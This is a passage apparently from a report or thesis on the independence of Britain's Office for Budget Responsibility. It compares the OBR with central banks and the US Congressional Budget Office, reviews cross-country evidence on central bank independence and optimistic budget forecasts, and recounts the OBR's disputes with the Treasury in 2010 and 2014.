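Those safeguards went into the framework document. The published version (HM Treasury, 2019) opens by stating that it "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities". It leaves the Treasury's most senior official to agree a suitable budget given the department's other priorities, and allows a review whenever the Treasury's own budget is under review. The attached letter shows that in March 2018 the Treasury committed about £3.05 million for 2018–19 and £2.75 million for 2019–20, but the £2.78 million for 2020–21 was only "indicative" because the government's spending plans ended in 2019–20.

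HM Treasury now makes a stronger promise in the 2026 Charter, which the Commons had to approve. The Treasury undertakes to keep the OBR's budget settled at least three years ahead at all times, and leaves the OBR to decide how to spend it. But the Treasury also writes the Charter. The rule about publishing a draft 28 days ahead covers guidance to the OBR and the details of the fiscal lock, so it doesn't seem to apply to the funding paragraph.

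A budget settled in advance can still shrink in real terms. The OBR reported that its funding would stay at the 2025–26 cash level for two more years, which would be a real cut of nearly 6% if prices rose by 3% a year. The OBR nevertheless welcomed the certainty and said it could plan its staffing better than before.

### Central banks and the Congressional Budget Office

Central bank laws specify who may give orders about interest rates. The Bank of England Act 1998 removed the Treasury's general power to direct monetary policy. The Treasury must define price stability in a written notice at least once a year. A Treasury official may attend and speak at meetings of the Bank's interest-rate committee but may not vote.

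Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, direct the Bank on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. This partly answers McCallum's complaint that a law only relocates the temptation to inflate. The Treasury can still give in, but only publicly and for a short time, so it can gain little from surprise inflation.

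Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects the European Central Bank (ECB), has no such override. It forbids the ECB, the national central banks and their governors to seek or take instructions from any government or EU institution. Under the same article, governments undertake not to try to influence the bankers.

In the United States, Congress set the Federal Reserve's goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the president chooses the seven governors, with the Senate's approval, but has no vote on interest rates.

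The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a forecaster like the OBR, but it works for the legislature. Congress created it in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to forecast the federal budget and estimate the cost of bills. That law also requires the CBO to discuss alternative ways of dividing up federal spending, which the OBR is not allowed to do.

| Body | Term of its leaders | Who can remove them | Money | Access to information | Who hears its reports |
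|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR | 5 years, twice at most | Chancellor, for listed reasons, if the Treasury Committee consents | Treasury grant, at the Treasury's discretion | Government information it reasonably needs | Parliament and the public |
| Bank of England | Governor: 8 years, once only | The Bank itself, for listed reasons, if the Chancellor consents | Own income and a levy on banks | Can require data from banks | The public, through quarterly reports; MPs by custom |
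| ECB | Executive Board: 8 years, once only | EU Court of Justice, if the ECB's own leaders apply | Own income; capital from national central banks | Data from national authorities or directly from firms | European Parliament, EU governments and the Commission |
| Federal Reserve | Governors: 14 years; chair: 4 years | President, "for cause" | Own income | Can require reports from banks | Committees of both chambers of Congress, twice a year |
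| CBO | Director: 4 years | Either chamber of Congress, by resolution, with no reason needed | Yearly vote of Congress | Material held by government agencies, unless disclosure is illegal | Congress and the public |

The three central banks fund themselves from their own income, while the two forecasters rely on grants because they publish their work for free and have no comparable income. The CBO's funding depends each year on the votes of the same politicians whose bills it evaluates for cost.

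In Britain, the Chancellor can start the process of dismissing the OBR's chair, but MPs can block it. Only the Bank of England can start dismissal proceedings against its governor, and the Chancellor can block them. MPs have no legal veto over the governor's appointment or dismissal. The Treasury Committee noted in passing that Osborne's argument for a veto might apply to other independent bodies with government-appointed chairs.

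The two groups also differ in their access to information. Fiscal councils need data from government departments and have a legal right to it, while central banks need data from private companies and can compel them to supply it. A provision copied from the OBR's section 9 would therefore give an AI assessor no right to see a developer's models.

### International standards

The usual benchmark for fiscal councils is a set of 22 principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in February 2014. The principles are recommendations that no court enforces. They recommend that a country define its council's mandate in high-level legislation, choose the leaders on merit, and set the length of their terms and the grounds for dismissing them in law. The law should also guarantee the council access to information and state any exceptions. The council should publish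 its reports free of charge and in its own name, choose its own programme of work and undergo outside evaluation.

The OBR does well against most of this list. The OECD recommends treating a council's budget like those of other independent bodies, such as audit offices, and says multi-year funding can give further protection. The OBR has been promised multi-year funding, but its budget does not go through a committee of MPs, as the National Audit Office's does. The CBO falls short on dismissal because its law lists no grounds for it.

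Directive (EU) 2024/1265 requires each EU member state to have at least one independent fiscal institution. It took effect in 2024 and gave governments until the end of 2025 to comply. The institution's members must be chosen for their experience and competence through transparent procedures. They may not take instructions from the budget authorities or anyone else, and must be able to speak publicly and promptly. The institution also needs adequate and stable resources, timely access to information and regular outside evaluation. The directive does not bind Britain, which is outside the EU.

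Countries can read words like "adequate" and "stable" differently, so a government could claim to have met the resources standard with either a three-year settlement set in law or a yearly grant that happens not to have fallen. The directive also leaves the length of terms to national law. Unlike the Act behind the OBR, it requires governments to follow some of the institution's assessments or explain publicly why they have not.

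### What a legal text can establish

A reader of these laws can work out who may lawfully do what, and can often find a gap before anyone uses it. The 2011 Act, for example, sets no deadline for replacing an OBR chair, and its schedule provides that a vacancy doesn't invalidate the OBR's work, so a Chancellor could leave the post empty for a long time without breaking the law. After the chair resigned in December 2025, the Treasury took more than six months to name a successor, according to the Treasury Committee. Reading the Act doesn't reveal whether the Treasury was slow because it was careful, disorganised or comfortable without a chair.

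The rules on dismissal have a similar gap. They apply when a Chancellor ends an appointment, but a member may also resign by writing to him, and the letter need not show whether she was pressured to leave. The assurance that the Chancellor will not use his contacts with the chair to influence forecasts is in the framework document, which has no legal force.

Some legal terms remain unsettled until a court interprets them. The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term, and the question reached the Supreme Court after President Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook in 2025. Weak legal protection can also matter less in practice than it seems. Either chamber of Congress could have dismissed a CBO director for any reason during the office's first fifty years, but neither ever did.

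## Cross-country studies of inflation and budget forecasts

The 2011 Act sets out who may dismiss the OBR's chair, but reading it can't show whether that rule improves the forecasts. Economists have tried to answer such questions by comparing inflation and forecast bias across many countries. They have studied central banks this way far more often than fiscal councils, because central banks are older and more numerous and nearly every country publishes an inflation rate.

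### Turning a law into a number

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, devised a scoring system that later researchers have copied and extended. They scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They rated each law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria, with 1 for the provision that leaves the bank freest to keep prices stable. The scores measure only independence as written in law, or de jure independence.

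Rules about the governor's term length, appointment, dismissal, and eligibility to hold another government post carry 20% of the weight. Rules about who sets policy and who has the final say when the bank and the government disagree carry 15%, as does the bank's legal objective. Limits on lending to the government carry the remaining 50%. A central bank that has to finance government spending does so by creating money, which tends to push up prices.

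West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had the highest score of the 1980s:

| Part of the law | Score (0 to 1) | Weight (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's term, appointment, dismissal and other posts | 0.69 | 20 | 13.75 |
| Who sets policy and who wins a conflict | 0.67 | 15 | 10.01 |
| Legal objective | 1.00 | 15 | 15.00 |
| Limits on direct loans to government | 0.67 | 15 | 10.05 |
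| Limits on lending through securities | 0.67 | 10 | 6.70 |
| Who decides the terms of lending | 0.67 | 10 | 6.70 |
| Who may borrow | 0.33 | 5 | 1.65 |
| Four smaller details of lending | 0.56 | 10 | 5.63 |
| Total | | 100 | 69.49 |

The Bundesbank's score of 0.69 for its governor is the average of four marks. It got 1 for the governor's term of more than eight years, 0.75 because the bank, the government and the legislature shared the appointment, 1 because the law had no provision for dismissal, and 0 because nothing stopped the governor from holding another government post. The bank also got 1 for its objective, as only West Germany and the Philippines gave their central banks an unequivocal mandate for stable prices.

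Applying the scoring system takes a fair amount of judgement. Cukierman and colleagues gave the United States 0 for dismissal, the score for a governor whom the executive can dismiss unconditionally, although the Federal Reserve Act protects governors from removal except "for cause". They were probably scoring the chair, whose leadership role the act does not protect in the same words. A score of 0.83, for dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, would have raised the American total from 0.48 to 0.52 and moved the Federal Reserve ahead of Denmark's central bank.

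The heavy weight on lending also means that changes in this component alone can move the overall score a lot. Britain's score rose from 0.21 in the 1950s to 0.43 in the 1960s and then fell back to 0.27 because its marks for lending changed, while its marks for the governor, policy conflicts and the objective stayed the same.

### Lower inflation in rich countries

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) contains the best-known result in this field. It compares the average of two earlier indices of central bank independence with inflation between 1955 and 1988 in 16 OECD countries. The correlation was about −0.84, where −1 would mean the countries lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, had inflation of around 3% a year, while Spain and New Zealand, with the least independent, had about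 8%.

Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control of the central bank affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Low inflation therefore did not seem to make these outcomes worse. This is hard to reconcile with Rogoff's theory, in which a strict central banker lowers inflation but causes larger swings in employment. Sixteen countries may be too few to reveal this effect, or the independent banks may not have been acting like Rogoff's banker.

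Results were more mixed in the wider sample studied by Cukierman and colleagues. They measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year (0.5 for 100% inflation), which kept a few countries with extreme inflation from dominating the results. In the industrial countries, a higher legal score had a statistically significant association with lower inflation. The estimate implies that moving from a law like Norway's or Belgium's (0.17) to one like West Germany's would lower annual inflation by about three percentage points.

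That result is sensitive to single countries, so it needs careful interpretation. Iceland, one of the 21 countries in the sample, had the highest inflation in the industrial group and changed its central bank governor only once in 29 years. When Cukierman and colleagues dropped it, their equation explained 61% of the variation instead of 34%, and the legal score became much more significant.

Which part of the law accounts for the link with inflation matters more for the design of other institutions. Cukierman and colleagues made a separate index from the limits on lending to the government and found that it explained industrial countries' inflation about as well as the whole score. The rules on the governor, on policy conflicts and on the objective made no significant contribution. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* that the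 most powerful component of the indices was of little use to Congress, because the Federal Reserve already cannot lend directly to the US government.

If legal independence lowers inflation by stopping governments from borrowing newly created money, more legally independent central banks should lend less to the public sector. Cukierman and colleagues found no significant link between the legal independence score and the growth of such lending, even among industrial countries, and concluded that financing the deficit mattered less than they had expected. Independence may work through other channels, such as cheap loans to businesses and support for the exchange rate, or countries with strict lending limits may have differed in other ways.

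Among developing countries, legal independence scores did not explain inflation. Peru, Argentina and Nicaragua all had above-average scores in the 1980s and some of the highest inflation in the world, while Morocco and Qatar had low scores and low inflation. The typical developing country's law was about as strong as the typical industrial country's, so weak drafting cannot be the main reason developing countries had higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues concluded that some developing countries had elaborate legal protections but overrode them when tempted.

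### Counting governors

Argentina shows how the written law can mislead. The central bank governor had a legal term of four years, but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors stayed in office for about 13 months on average. A researcher who read only the law would have given Argentina's central bank the same score for tenure as the Federal Reserve.

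Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor, as a measure of de facto independence. A turnover rate of 0.2 means one change every five years, and Argentina's was 0.93. They reasoned that a government that often replaces governors can pick compliant ones, and that a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to plan beyond it. Elections are usually at least four years apart, so they expected turnover to start doing real damage somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year.

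In developing countries, faster turnover of central bank governors went with much higher inflation. The estimate implies that a country that replaced its governor every year instead of every five years would have inflation of roughly 64% instead of 20%. The legal score still added no explanatory power once turnover was in the equation. In industrial countries, the legal score was related to inflation and turnover was not. No rich country changed governors more than once every five years on average, and the small differences in turnover between them explained little of the variation in inflation.

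The rank correlation between the legal score and turnover was close to zero, both across all countries and within each group. This is partly because some governments break their own laws. High turnover can be a sign that a government sacks its governors, but low turnover does not show that they are independent, because a governor who always does what the finance minister wants can keep the job for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain, where governors stayed for an average of ten years or more.

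A long legal term does not guarantee that a central bank governor will stay long. The legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in how often governors changed. Cukierman and colleagues also tested whether inflation depended on how far governors fell short of their legal terms. The shortfall seemed to matter when they tested it alone, but the effect disappeared once they included turnover. On this evidence, how long governors actually stay matters for inflation, regardless of their legal terms.

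Their third measure was a questionnaire about actual practice, which monetary specialists at central banks answered for 23 countries. The questions included whether the bank had ever won a clear conflict with the government and who set its budget. When they put all three measures into one equation for 22 countries, the questionnaire and turnover both helped to explain inflation in the 1980s, while the legal score did not. The sample was small and not random. The answers also produced some odd results, such as ranking Costa Rica's central bank second only to the Bundesbank in a decade when the country's inflation averaged over 20% a year.

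### Does independence cause low inflation?

All these results are correlations, and they have at least three possible explanations. Independence may lower inflation, low inflation may make independence easier to keep, or something else may cause both.

Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover of central bank governors in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that inflation predicted later turnover, evidence that causation runs in both directions. They estimated that a country whose prices had doubled every year would change its governor about 0.27 times more per year in the following decade than one with stable prices, or roughly one additional change every four years. They described a vicious circle in which high inflation tarnishes the central bank's reputation, making it easier to dismiss the governor, whose successor is then less able to resist political pressure.

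To separate the two effects, they re-estimated the equation using the previous decade's turnover and inflation to predict current turnover. The link with inflation got stronger. This rules out the explanation that a burst of inflation in the 1980s led to governors being sacked in the same decade. A lasting cause, such as civil conflict or a tax system that collects too little, could still explain the link, because a country with that problem in the 1970s probably still had it in the 1980s.

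The American economist Adam Posen proposed one such cause, the financial sector's opposition to inflation, in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995). Inflation erodes the value of what people owe banks and other lenders, and in some countries lenders are well placed to lobby against it. Posen estimated the strength of this opposition from features such as whether banks could also deal in securities, whether the central bank supervised them, and whether the country was a federation. Countries with strong financial opposition to inflation tended to have both independent central banks and low inflation. Once he took that opposition into account, the independence index did not help explain inflation. On this view, a law that protects the central bank works only as long as someone powerful supports it, which is close to McCallum's objection.

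One weakness in Posen's argument is that the financial and political features he uses are also products of history, and a country that fears inflation might well design its banking laws with that in mind. But he showed that the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation could easily reflect interests that the indices do not measure. The German survey that King cited points to public opinion as a similar cause.

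In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron added controls for a country's openness to trade, public debt, political stability and past inflation, among other things. With these controls, central bank independence mattered relatively little for inflation, while openness and the government's need for revenue mattered more. *Central bank independence and inflation performance* found that the structure of the labour market, the exchange rate system and the central bank's role as a regulator also helped explain inflation.

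In the data of Cukierman and colleagues, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Austria, Panama and the Bahamas all had lower inflation in the 1980s than their independence scores predicted, because each tied its currency to a more stable one. In Japan and South Korea, the central banks were dependent, but the governments wanted stable prices. Independence is therefore not necessary for low inflation, though countries without it seem to have less protection against shocks. Every country with inflation above 50% a year scored below average on the combined index of legal independence and governor turnover. However, Cukierman and colleagues had chosen the index's weights to fit inflation, which produced some of the match.

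Because so many results conflicted, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in a meta-analysis, *Inflation and central bank independence* (2010). They found a good deal of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and reject dull ones, but independence was still associated with lower inflation after they corrected for this bias. This is the best reason not to dismiss the whole literature. However, a meta-analysis cannot correct a flaw that the studies share, so if cause and effect are confused in most of them, the pooled result will have the same problem.

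Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, offered a way to reconcile some of these findings. A new central bank law has little to correct where courts, parliaments and voters already restrain politicians, and where nothing restrains them, politicians will sign the law and ignore it. The reform should therefore help most in countries between these extremes, and they found evidence that it does. They also found that some governments that lost control of the central bank raised public spending instead, as political pressure shifted to fiscal policy.

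### Newer indices and political pressure on the Federal Reserve

Central bank laws have changed a great deal since Cukierman and colleagues scored them. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010), 32 of 51 emerging and developing economies had weakly independent central banks in the 1980s, and none had a strongly independent one. By 2003, only 6 of 70 had weakly independent central banks and 15 had strongly independent ones. Inflation in these countries fell sharply over the same period.

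Comparing a country's inflation before and after it reformed its central bank is a flawed test of whether independence lowers inflation, for two reasons. First, many governments made these reforms in the 1990s because inflation was very high. Very high inflation often falls whatever a government does, because few countries can tolerate it for long, so a reform made at the peak will often look successful even if it had no effect. Second, inflation also fell in countries that didn't change their laws. For example, the St. Louis Fed found that the Federal Reserve had not become more independent on a legal measure, yet American inflation had slowed markedly.

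Among advanced economies, the number of strongly independent central banks rose from none to 13, mostly because of the treaty that created the European Central Bank. A dozen countries that came to share a central bank under the same treaty are statistically closer to one observation than to twelve.

Ana Carolina Garriga, a political scientist, later applied the scoring system of Cukierman and colleagues to 182 countries from 1970 to 2012 and has since extended the data. Cukierman and colleagues had given each country one score per period, but Masciandaro and Romelli (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, used indices that follow each law as it changes, in 65 countries from 1972 to 2014. Researchers can therefore compare a country with itself before and after a reform, so that permanent features such as geography or a long memory of hyperinflation do not affect the comparison.

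Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* adds criteria that the 1992 legal index left out, covering the bank's own finances and its duties to report and disclose. These correspond roughly to a protected budget and a publication right. In his data, governments were more likely to reform when neighbouring countries had done so or when they were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This outside pressure is useful to statisticians because it means that not every reform grew out of a country's own dislike of inflation.

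Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) studies political pressure directly within a single country. Drechsel used archival records to count personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Because a meeting may be harmless, he used a well-documented episode to identify how political pressure shows up in economic data: President Nixon's campaign to make the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, loosen policy before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, sustained for six months, would raise the price level by about 8% in the long run without increasing output.

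The result depends heavily on how well one president's behaviour represents other presidents'. But it covers political pressure applied without changing the law, which the legal indices cannot detect. Cukierman and colleagues gave the United States the same score, 0.48, in all four of their periods, because Nixon did not need to change the law. Drechsel's estimates also make Barro and Gordon's model, in which the government ends up with more inflation and no more jobs, look more realistic.

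### Optimism in budget forecasts

Economists judge budget forecasts by their bias, or average error, as well as their accuracy. A ministry that forecasts growth 2 points too high one year and 2 points too low the next is inaccurate but unbiased. One that is always half a point too high is more accurate but biased, and a finance minister can spend the revenue expected from that extra growth before anyone knows the forecast was wrong.

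Lars Jonung and Martin Larch, in *Improving Fiscal Policy in the EU* (2006), found that finance ministries in several European countries had tended to overestimate growth, especially in Germany and Italy, but that Britain's had not. They proposed having independent bodies make the forecasts instead.

In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel found the same habit elsewhere by comparing 33 countries' budget forecasts with the outcomes. On average, governments expected a better budget balance than they got, by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of £3 trillion, 1.5% of GDP is £45 billion. The increase in later years matters as much as the size of the error, because a minister can base a plan on third-year savings that don't happen.

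Ministers have more reason to publish optimistic forecasts when a rule would otherwise force them to cut spending. Frankel and Jesse Schreger, in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), studied countries that had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Governments over the limit tended to forecast a quick improvement that did not happen. A country could therefore forecast that it would comply every year while its actual deficit stayed above the limit. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), found that breaches are common. Between 2009 and 2019, about 60% of advanced economies with debt rules had debts above their limits.

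Frankel and Schreger found less optimism in eurozone countries where an independent institution made its own budget forecasts. In an earlier paper, Frankel emphasised Chile as an exception, because its forecasts showed no tendency towards optimism over his sample. Chile's finance ministry leaves it to panels of outside experts to estimate how fast the economy can grow and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. This is evidence from only one country, which had good years for copper, but the arrangement does keep ministers from setting the assumptions they would most like to adjust.

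### Fiscal councils and their features

Frankel and his colleagues could study only a few independent forecasters, but the number of councils has grown since then. The IMF's *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Much of the recent growth was in emerging economies, which had 12 councils in 2014 and 21 in 2024. Even so, fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a council to monitor those rules.

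Few of these bodies resemble the OBR. According to Alonso and colleagues, about 81% of councils assess the government's forecasts and 78% monitor its fiscal rules, but only 31% prepare forecasts of their own. About 39% estimate the cost of policies. Staff sizes range from three to more than 200. A typical council is led by around six members, who can be reappointed in most countries.

The evidence on whether fiscal councils improve forecasts comes mostly from Europe. Beetsma, Debrun and five co-authors found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019) that European Union countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and kept more closely to their fiscal rules. This gives some support to the earlier theory by Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof that councils help by informing voters, although the European data do not directly test that explanation.

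Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, who compiled the first version of the IMF's dataset in 2014, found stronger public finances and better forecasts where a fiscal council was well designed. The features that mattered in their results were operational independence from politicians, a role in producing or publicly assessing forecasts, a duty to monitor fiscal rules, and a strong presence in public debate. Their results give little reason to expect much from a council without these features.

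Presence in public debate is an awkward item on that list because no law can create it. It may also be partly a result of good work. Journalists quote councils that have been right before, so accurate forecasts could lead to press coverage instead of resulting from it. Operational independence has a similar problem, because a government that intends to forecast honestly has less reason to refuse an independent council, or to set up a weak one, than a government that intends to cheat.

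### Small samples

The number of forecasts is also small. Suppose a researcher has ten years of a finance ministry's growth forecasts, which typically miss by about 2 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty around the average error is 2 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.6 points. The forecasts would have to be too optimistic by more than about 1.2 points a year, on average, for her to confidently distinguish bias from chance. She would probably not detect a bias of half a point, which would be worth billions to a Chancellor.

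Pooling countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic each made nearly every forecaster in the world too optimistic at once. The errors of 20 countries in those years are therefore not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Many councils were created just after 2008, so comparing forecasts before and after their creation may also credit them with a change that came from the end of the crisis, or from ministries that the crisis had made more cautious.

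The dataset also has a selection bias. Alonso and colleagues included only councils that were working and visible at the end of 2024, for example with an up-to-date website. This definition is sensible, but it leaves out any council that its government had closed or silenced by then. A researcher who used the list to study whether weak protection leads to failure would be looking mainly at survivors.

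### Four protections in one bundle

Anyone designing a new institution would benefit most from knowing the separate effects of a statutory footing, security of tenure, a protected budget and the right to publish, but no cross-country study has isolated any of them. This is partly because there are too few councils. Four protections that a body either has or lacks can combine in 16 ways, so even if 54 councils were spread evenly, there would be only about three for each combination.

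Cross-country studies have not separated the effects of individual protections, because countries tend to adopt them together. Alonso and colleagues scored each council out of 3 for its tasks, independence and communications. Countries with high scores also tended to have strong fiscal rules, with a correlation of 0.55 across the sample and 0.62 among emerging and developing economies. A government that takes its budget seriously passes a good law, funds the council properly and writes a sensible debt rule, often within a few years. If its forecasts then improve, nobody can tell from the statistics which of these measures helped, or whether the government's change of attitude explains the whole improvement.

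The indices also measure the four protections unevenly:

| Protection | Legal index of Cukierman and colleagues | Council index of Alonso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Takes it for granted | Scores whether a law or treaty guarantees independence |
| Security of tenure | Term and dismissal rules, 10% of the total | Leaves it out |
| Protected budget | Leaves it out | Scores budget safeguards and multi-year funding |
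| Publication right | Leaves it out | Scores whether the council publishes, without asking whether it has a right to |

The central bank studies cannot test the effect of having a law, because Cukierman and colleagues scored the text of each bank's charter, so every bank in the sample had one. Their results only compare better laws with worse ones. Some fiscal councils get their mandate from an executive decision rather than a law, which the IMF's definition allows, but these are a minority and tend to differ from the others in several other ways.

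Tenure has come closest to being tested separately, and the results conflict. Cukierman and colleagues found that the rules on a governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant difference to inflation in any group of countries they examined, but how long governors actually stayed in office made a large difference in developing countries. These results do not prove that fixed terms are useless, because a rule that everyone obeys leaves little variation to study. Rich countries almost never changed governors quickly, whatever their laws said.

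Budgets and publication have had even less attention. The 1992 questionnaire included questions on who decided the central bank's budget and its officials' salaries, but the answers made up only 10% of a single combined score. Alonso and colleagues noted that some fiscal councils' resources are not protected well enough for the scope of their mandates, but the Alonso dataset records only the legal arrangements, not whether governments follow them.

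## The Office for Budget Responsibility from 2010 to 2026

The history of a single council can sometimes show which of the four protections mattered at a given moment, whereas cross-country statistics cannot separate them. The OBR is a useful case because it began without a statute and has since been through several public disputes, most of them documented in letters, emails or transcripts.

### The interim office

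George Osborne launched an interim OBR on 17 May 2010. The OBR had no statutory basis yet, so the National Audit Office kept its legal duty to examine the assumptions behind budget forecasts. Osborne also asked the auditors to check whether the OBR had reached its assumptions independently. Sir Alan Budd, a former chief economic adviser to the Treasury, led the OBR with two other economists, Geoffrey Dicks and Graham Parker. They published forecasts on 14 June and on 22 June, the day of Osborne's emergency budget.

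Budd, Dicks and Parker worked inside the Treasury. At the busiest point, more than 100 officials from the Treasury, the tax authority and the welfare department were helping them, and some of the Treasury officials were also advising Osborne on the same budget. In *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010), the three stated that no minister had been involved in the forecasts at any stage, and they saw no conflict of interest in the officials' double role. They acknowledged that some people doubted their independence because of their location and their reliance on officials. The National Audit Office's *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010) restates an earlier conclusion that the interim body had reached the key assumptions in both June forecasts independently.

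The trouble began at the end of June, when newspapers reported from a leaked OBR document that the budget would cost an extra 700,000 jobs. The OBR published revised figures late on the morning of 30 June, just before Prime Minister's Questions. The Independent reported that the OBR had cut its estimate of the jobs lost to spending cuts over five years from 775,000 to 600,000. David Cameron used the new figures to tell MPs that fewer public-sector workers would lose their jobs in the next two financial years than under Labour's plans.

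The revision rested on new assumptions about public sector pensions and promotions, and the OBR soon conceded that the revised figure was not comparable with the estimate for Labour's plans, according to Public Finance's *OBR's independence in doubt after revisions to forecasts*.

Two weeks later, Budd told MPs that nobody had pressed him to change the numbers or bring the release forward. He said the decision was his own and that he had published as soon as he could after the leak (Williams, 2010, *Outgoing OBR chair denies political interference*). But he also said that the figures had been circulating in the Treasury since the previous Friday (O'Grady, 2010, *Independence of OBR called into question*), and that he was not sure whether the Prime Minister's office had seen them. Andrew Tyrie, the new chair of the Treasury Committee, thought the release had done "quite a bit of damage" to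 the OBR's reputation.

Budd may well have been right that there was no pressure, but he could not prove it to readers who suspected him of shading the figures, because no rule fixed the date of such a release or limited who could see the figures beforehand. The auditors had cleared the June forecasts, but this release came eight days after the second of them and needed only a decision by three people in the Treasury building.

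Budd's departure caused the same difficulty. He left when his three-month contract ended, but many people had expected him to stay longer, so his exit looked like a protest. A JP Morgan economist told The Independent that it looked "distinctly odd". Budd denied that he had fallen out with Osborne. If he had been one year into a five-year term, outsiders could have inferred more from his decision to leave or stay.

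In September 2010 the Treasury Committee called for the coming law to make the OBR a legal person that appoints its own staff, with a clear remit, a right to the information it needs and help from officials. The committee's list, printed in Taxation magazine, also included a veto for MPs over the appointment and dismissal of the OBR's leaders, and a small group of unpaid non-executives to support those leaders. Most of this went into the 2011 Act, but HM Treasury declined the committee's proposal for a five-year review.

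The committee also adopted the auditors' six tests of independence for future use. The last test, whether the OBR's leaders controlled the content of their reports and how they released them, has caused the office the most difficulty.

### The drafting requests of 2014

In December 2014 the OBR calculated that Osborne's spending plans would take government spending to its lowest share of GDP since the 1930s. The main cut was to day-to-day spending by central government on public services, which would fall from 21.2% of GDP in 2009–10 to 12.6% in 2019–20. The calculation gave Osborne's opponents a strong argument five months before an election.

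The Treasury had an advance copy of the report for just under two days, and the rules allowed officials to comment only on matters of fact. One official admitted in an email that "we haven't strictly stuck to the 'factual changes only' requests", and sent a full list of suggestions. Civil Service World's *MPs to quiz Office for Budget Responsibility chief over Treasury influence* reports that the suggestions included reconsidering the phrase "steep cuts" and the claim that spending would fall "considerably further" as a share of GDP.

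Nobody outside government knew about this for nine months. Someone requested the emails under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Treasury first took extra time to consider whether releasing them would be in the public interest (HM Treasury, *FOI letter re OBR forecasts of GDP*). *The Times* published them in September 2015, the day before the Treasury Committee was due to hold a hearing on a second term for Robert Chote, the OBR's chair.

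The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) records Chote's defence. He refused to criticise a fairly junior official for offering unsolicited drafting advice, since "we write what we want". Two expressions the MPs asked about, "rather convoluted" and "top-sliced", had been removed from the text. Chote said he had replaced the first with a published paper showing how the formula had evolved, which made the point better. The comparison with the 1930s stayed in the executive summary. He said serious interference would mean repeated requests or requests with threats attached, and promised to tell the Chancellor to "buzz off" and report him to the committee if that happened.

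Tyrie asked for every exchange from the two days and Chote agreed, but the OBR later resisted handing over the emails. When the committee's staff read them, they found that Treasury officials had requested non-factual changes, and that some of the requests had originated with the Chief Secretary, the Treasury's second most senior minister. The OBR had accepted some requests. The Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016) concluded that the changes made no material difference to the analysis, but that such requests seemed routine. Tyrie said that it looked like a minister "trying to lean on the OBR". The Treasury replied that its officials and ministers had acted entirely properly, according to Public Finance's *Treasury broke rules of engagement with OBR, say MPs* (2016).

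The Act protected the OBR's numbers. It gives the OBR complete discretion over its analysis and ministers no say in the text, so Chote could ignore an official's request without breaking any rule. It is less clear that the Act protected the wording. Softening an adjective doesn't change a forecast, but many more people read the adjective than the tables. A council that has influence only through its readers should probably care more about such changes than Chote seemed to.

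The safeguards were weakest at detecting ministers' requests. The OBR logged contacts with ministers, their private offices and their political advisers, but not with ordinary officials, so a minister's request passed on by an official could go unrecorded. MPs learned of the request in this case only because somebody asked for the emails and a newspaper printed them. The committee asked for a revised memorandum of understanding that would define who could see drafts and why, and said it might repeat the inspection from time to time. Such occasional inspections require almost no resources and are effective even when officials have never heard of the memorandum.

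Chote's position in those months shows the problem with a renewable term. His first term ended in October 2015, and the Chancellor announced only on 3 September, four days before the deadline, that he wanted to reappoint him. Chote had spent the previous winter resisting the Treasury's edits while the Chancellor was free to replace him. This seems not to have swayed him, after 20 years of threats from politicians as a journalist and at a think tank. Kevin Page, who had run Canada's budget office and wrote the first outside review of the OBR, had warned that it depended heavily on having a robust person at the top, and the committee agreed that the OBR did not yet have a reputation separate from that of its leaders.

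### The forecast record

Osborne created the OBR mainly to take politics out of the official forecasts. If he succeeded, the forecasts should have become less optimistic. The OBR has to evaluate its own accuracy every year, so there is a good deal of evidence on whether they did.

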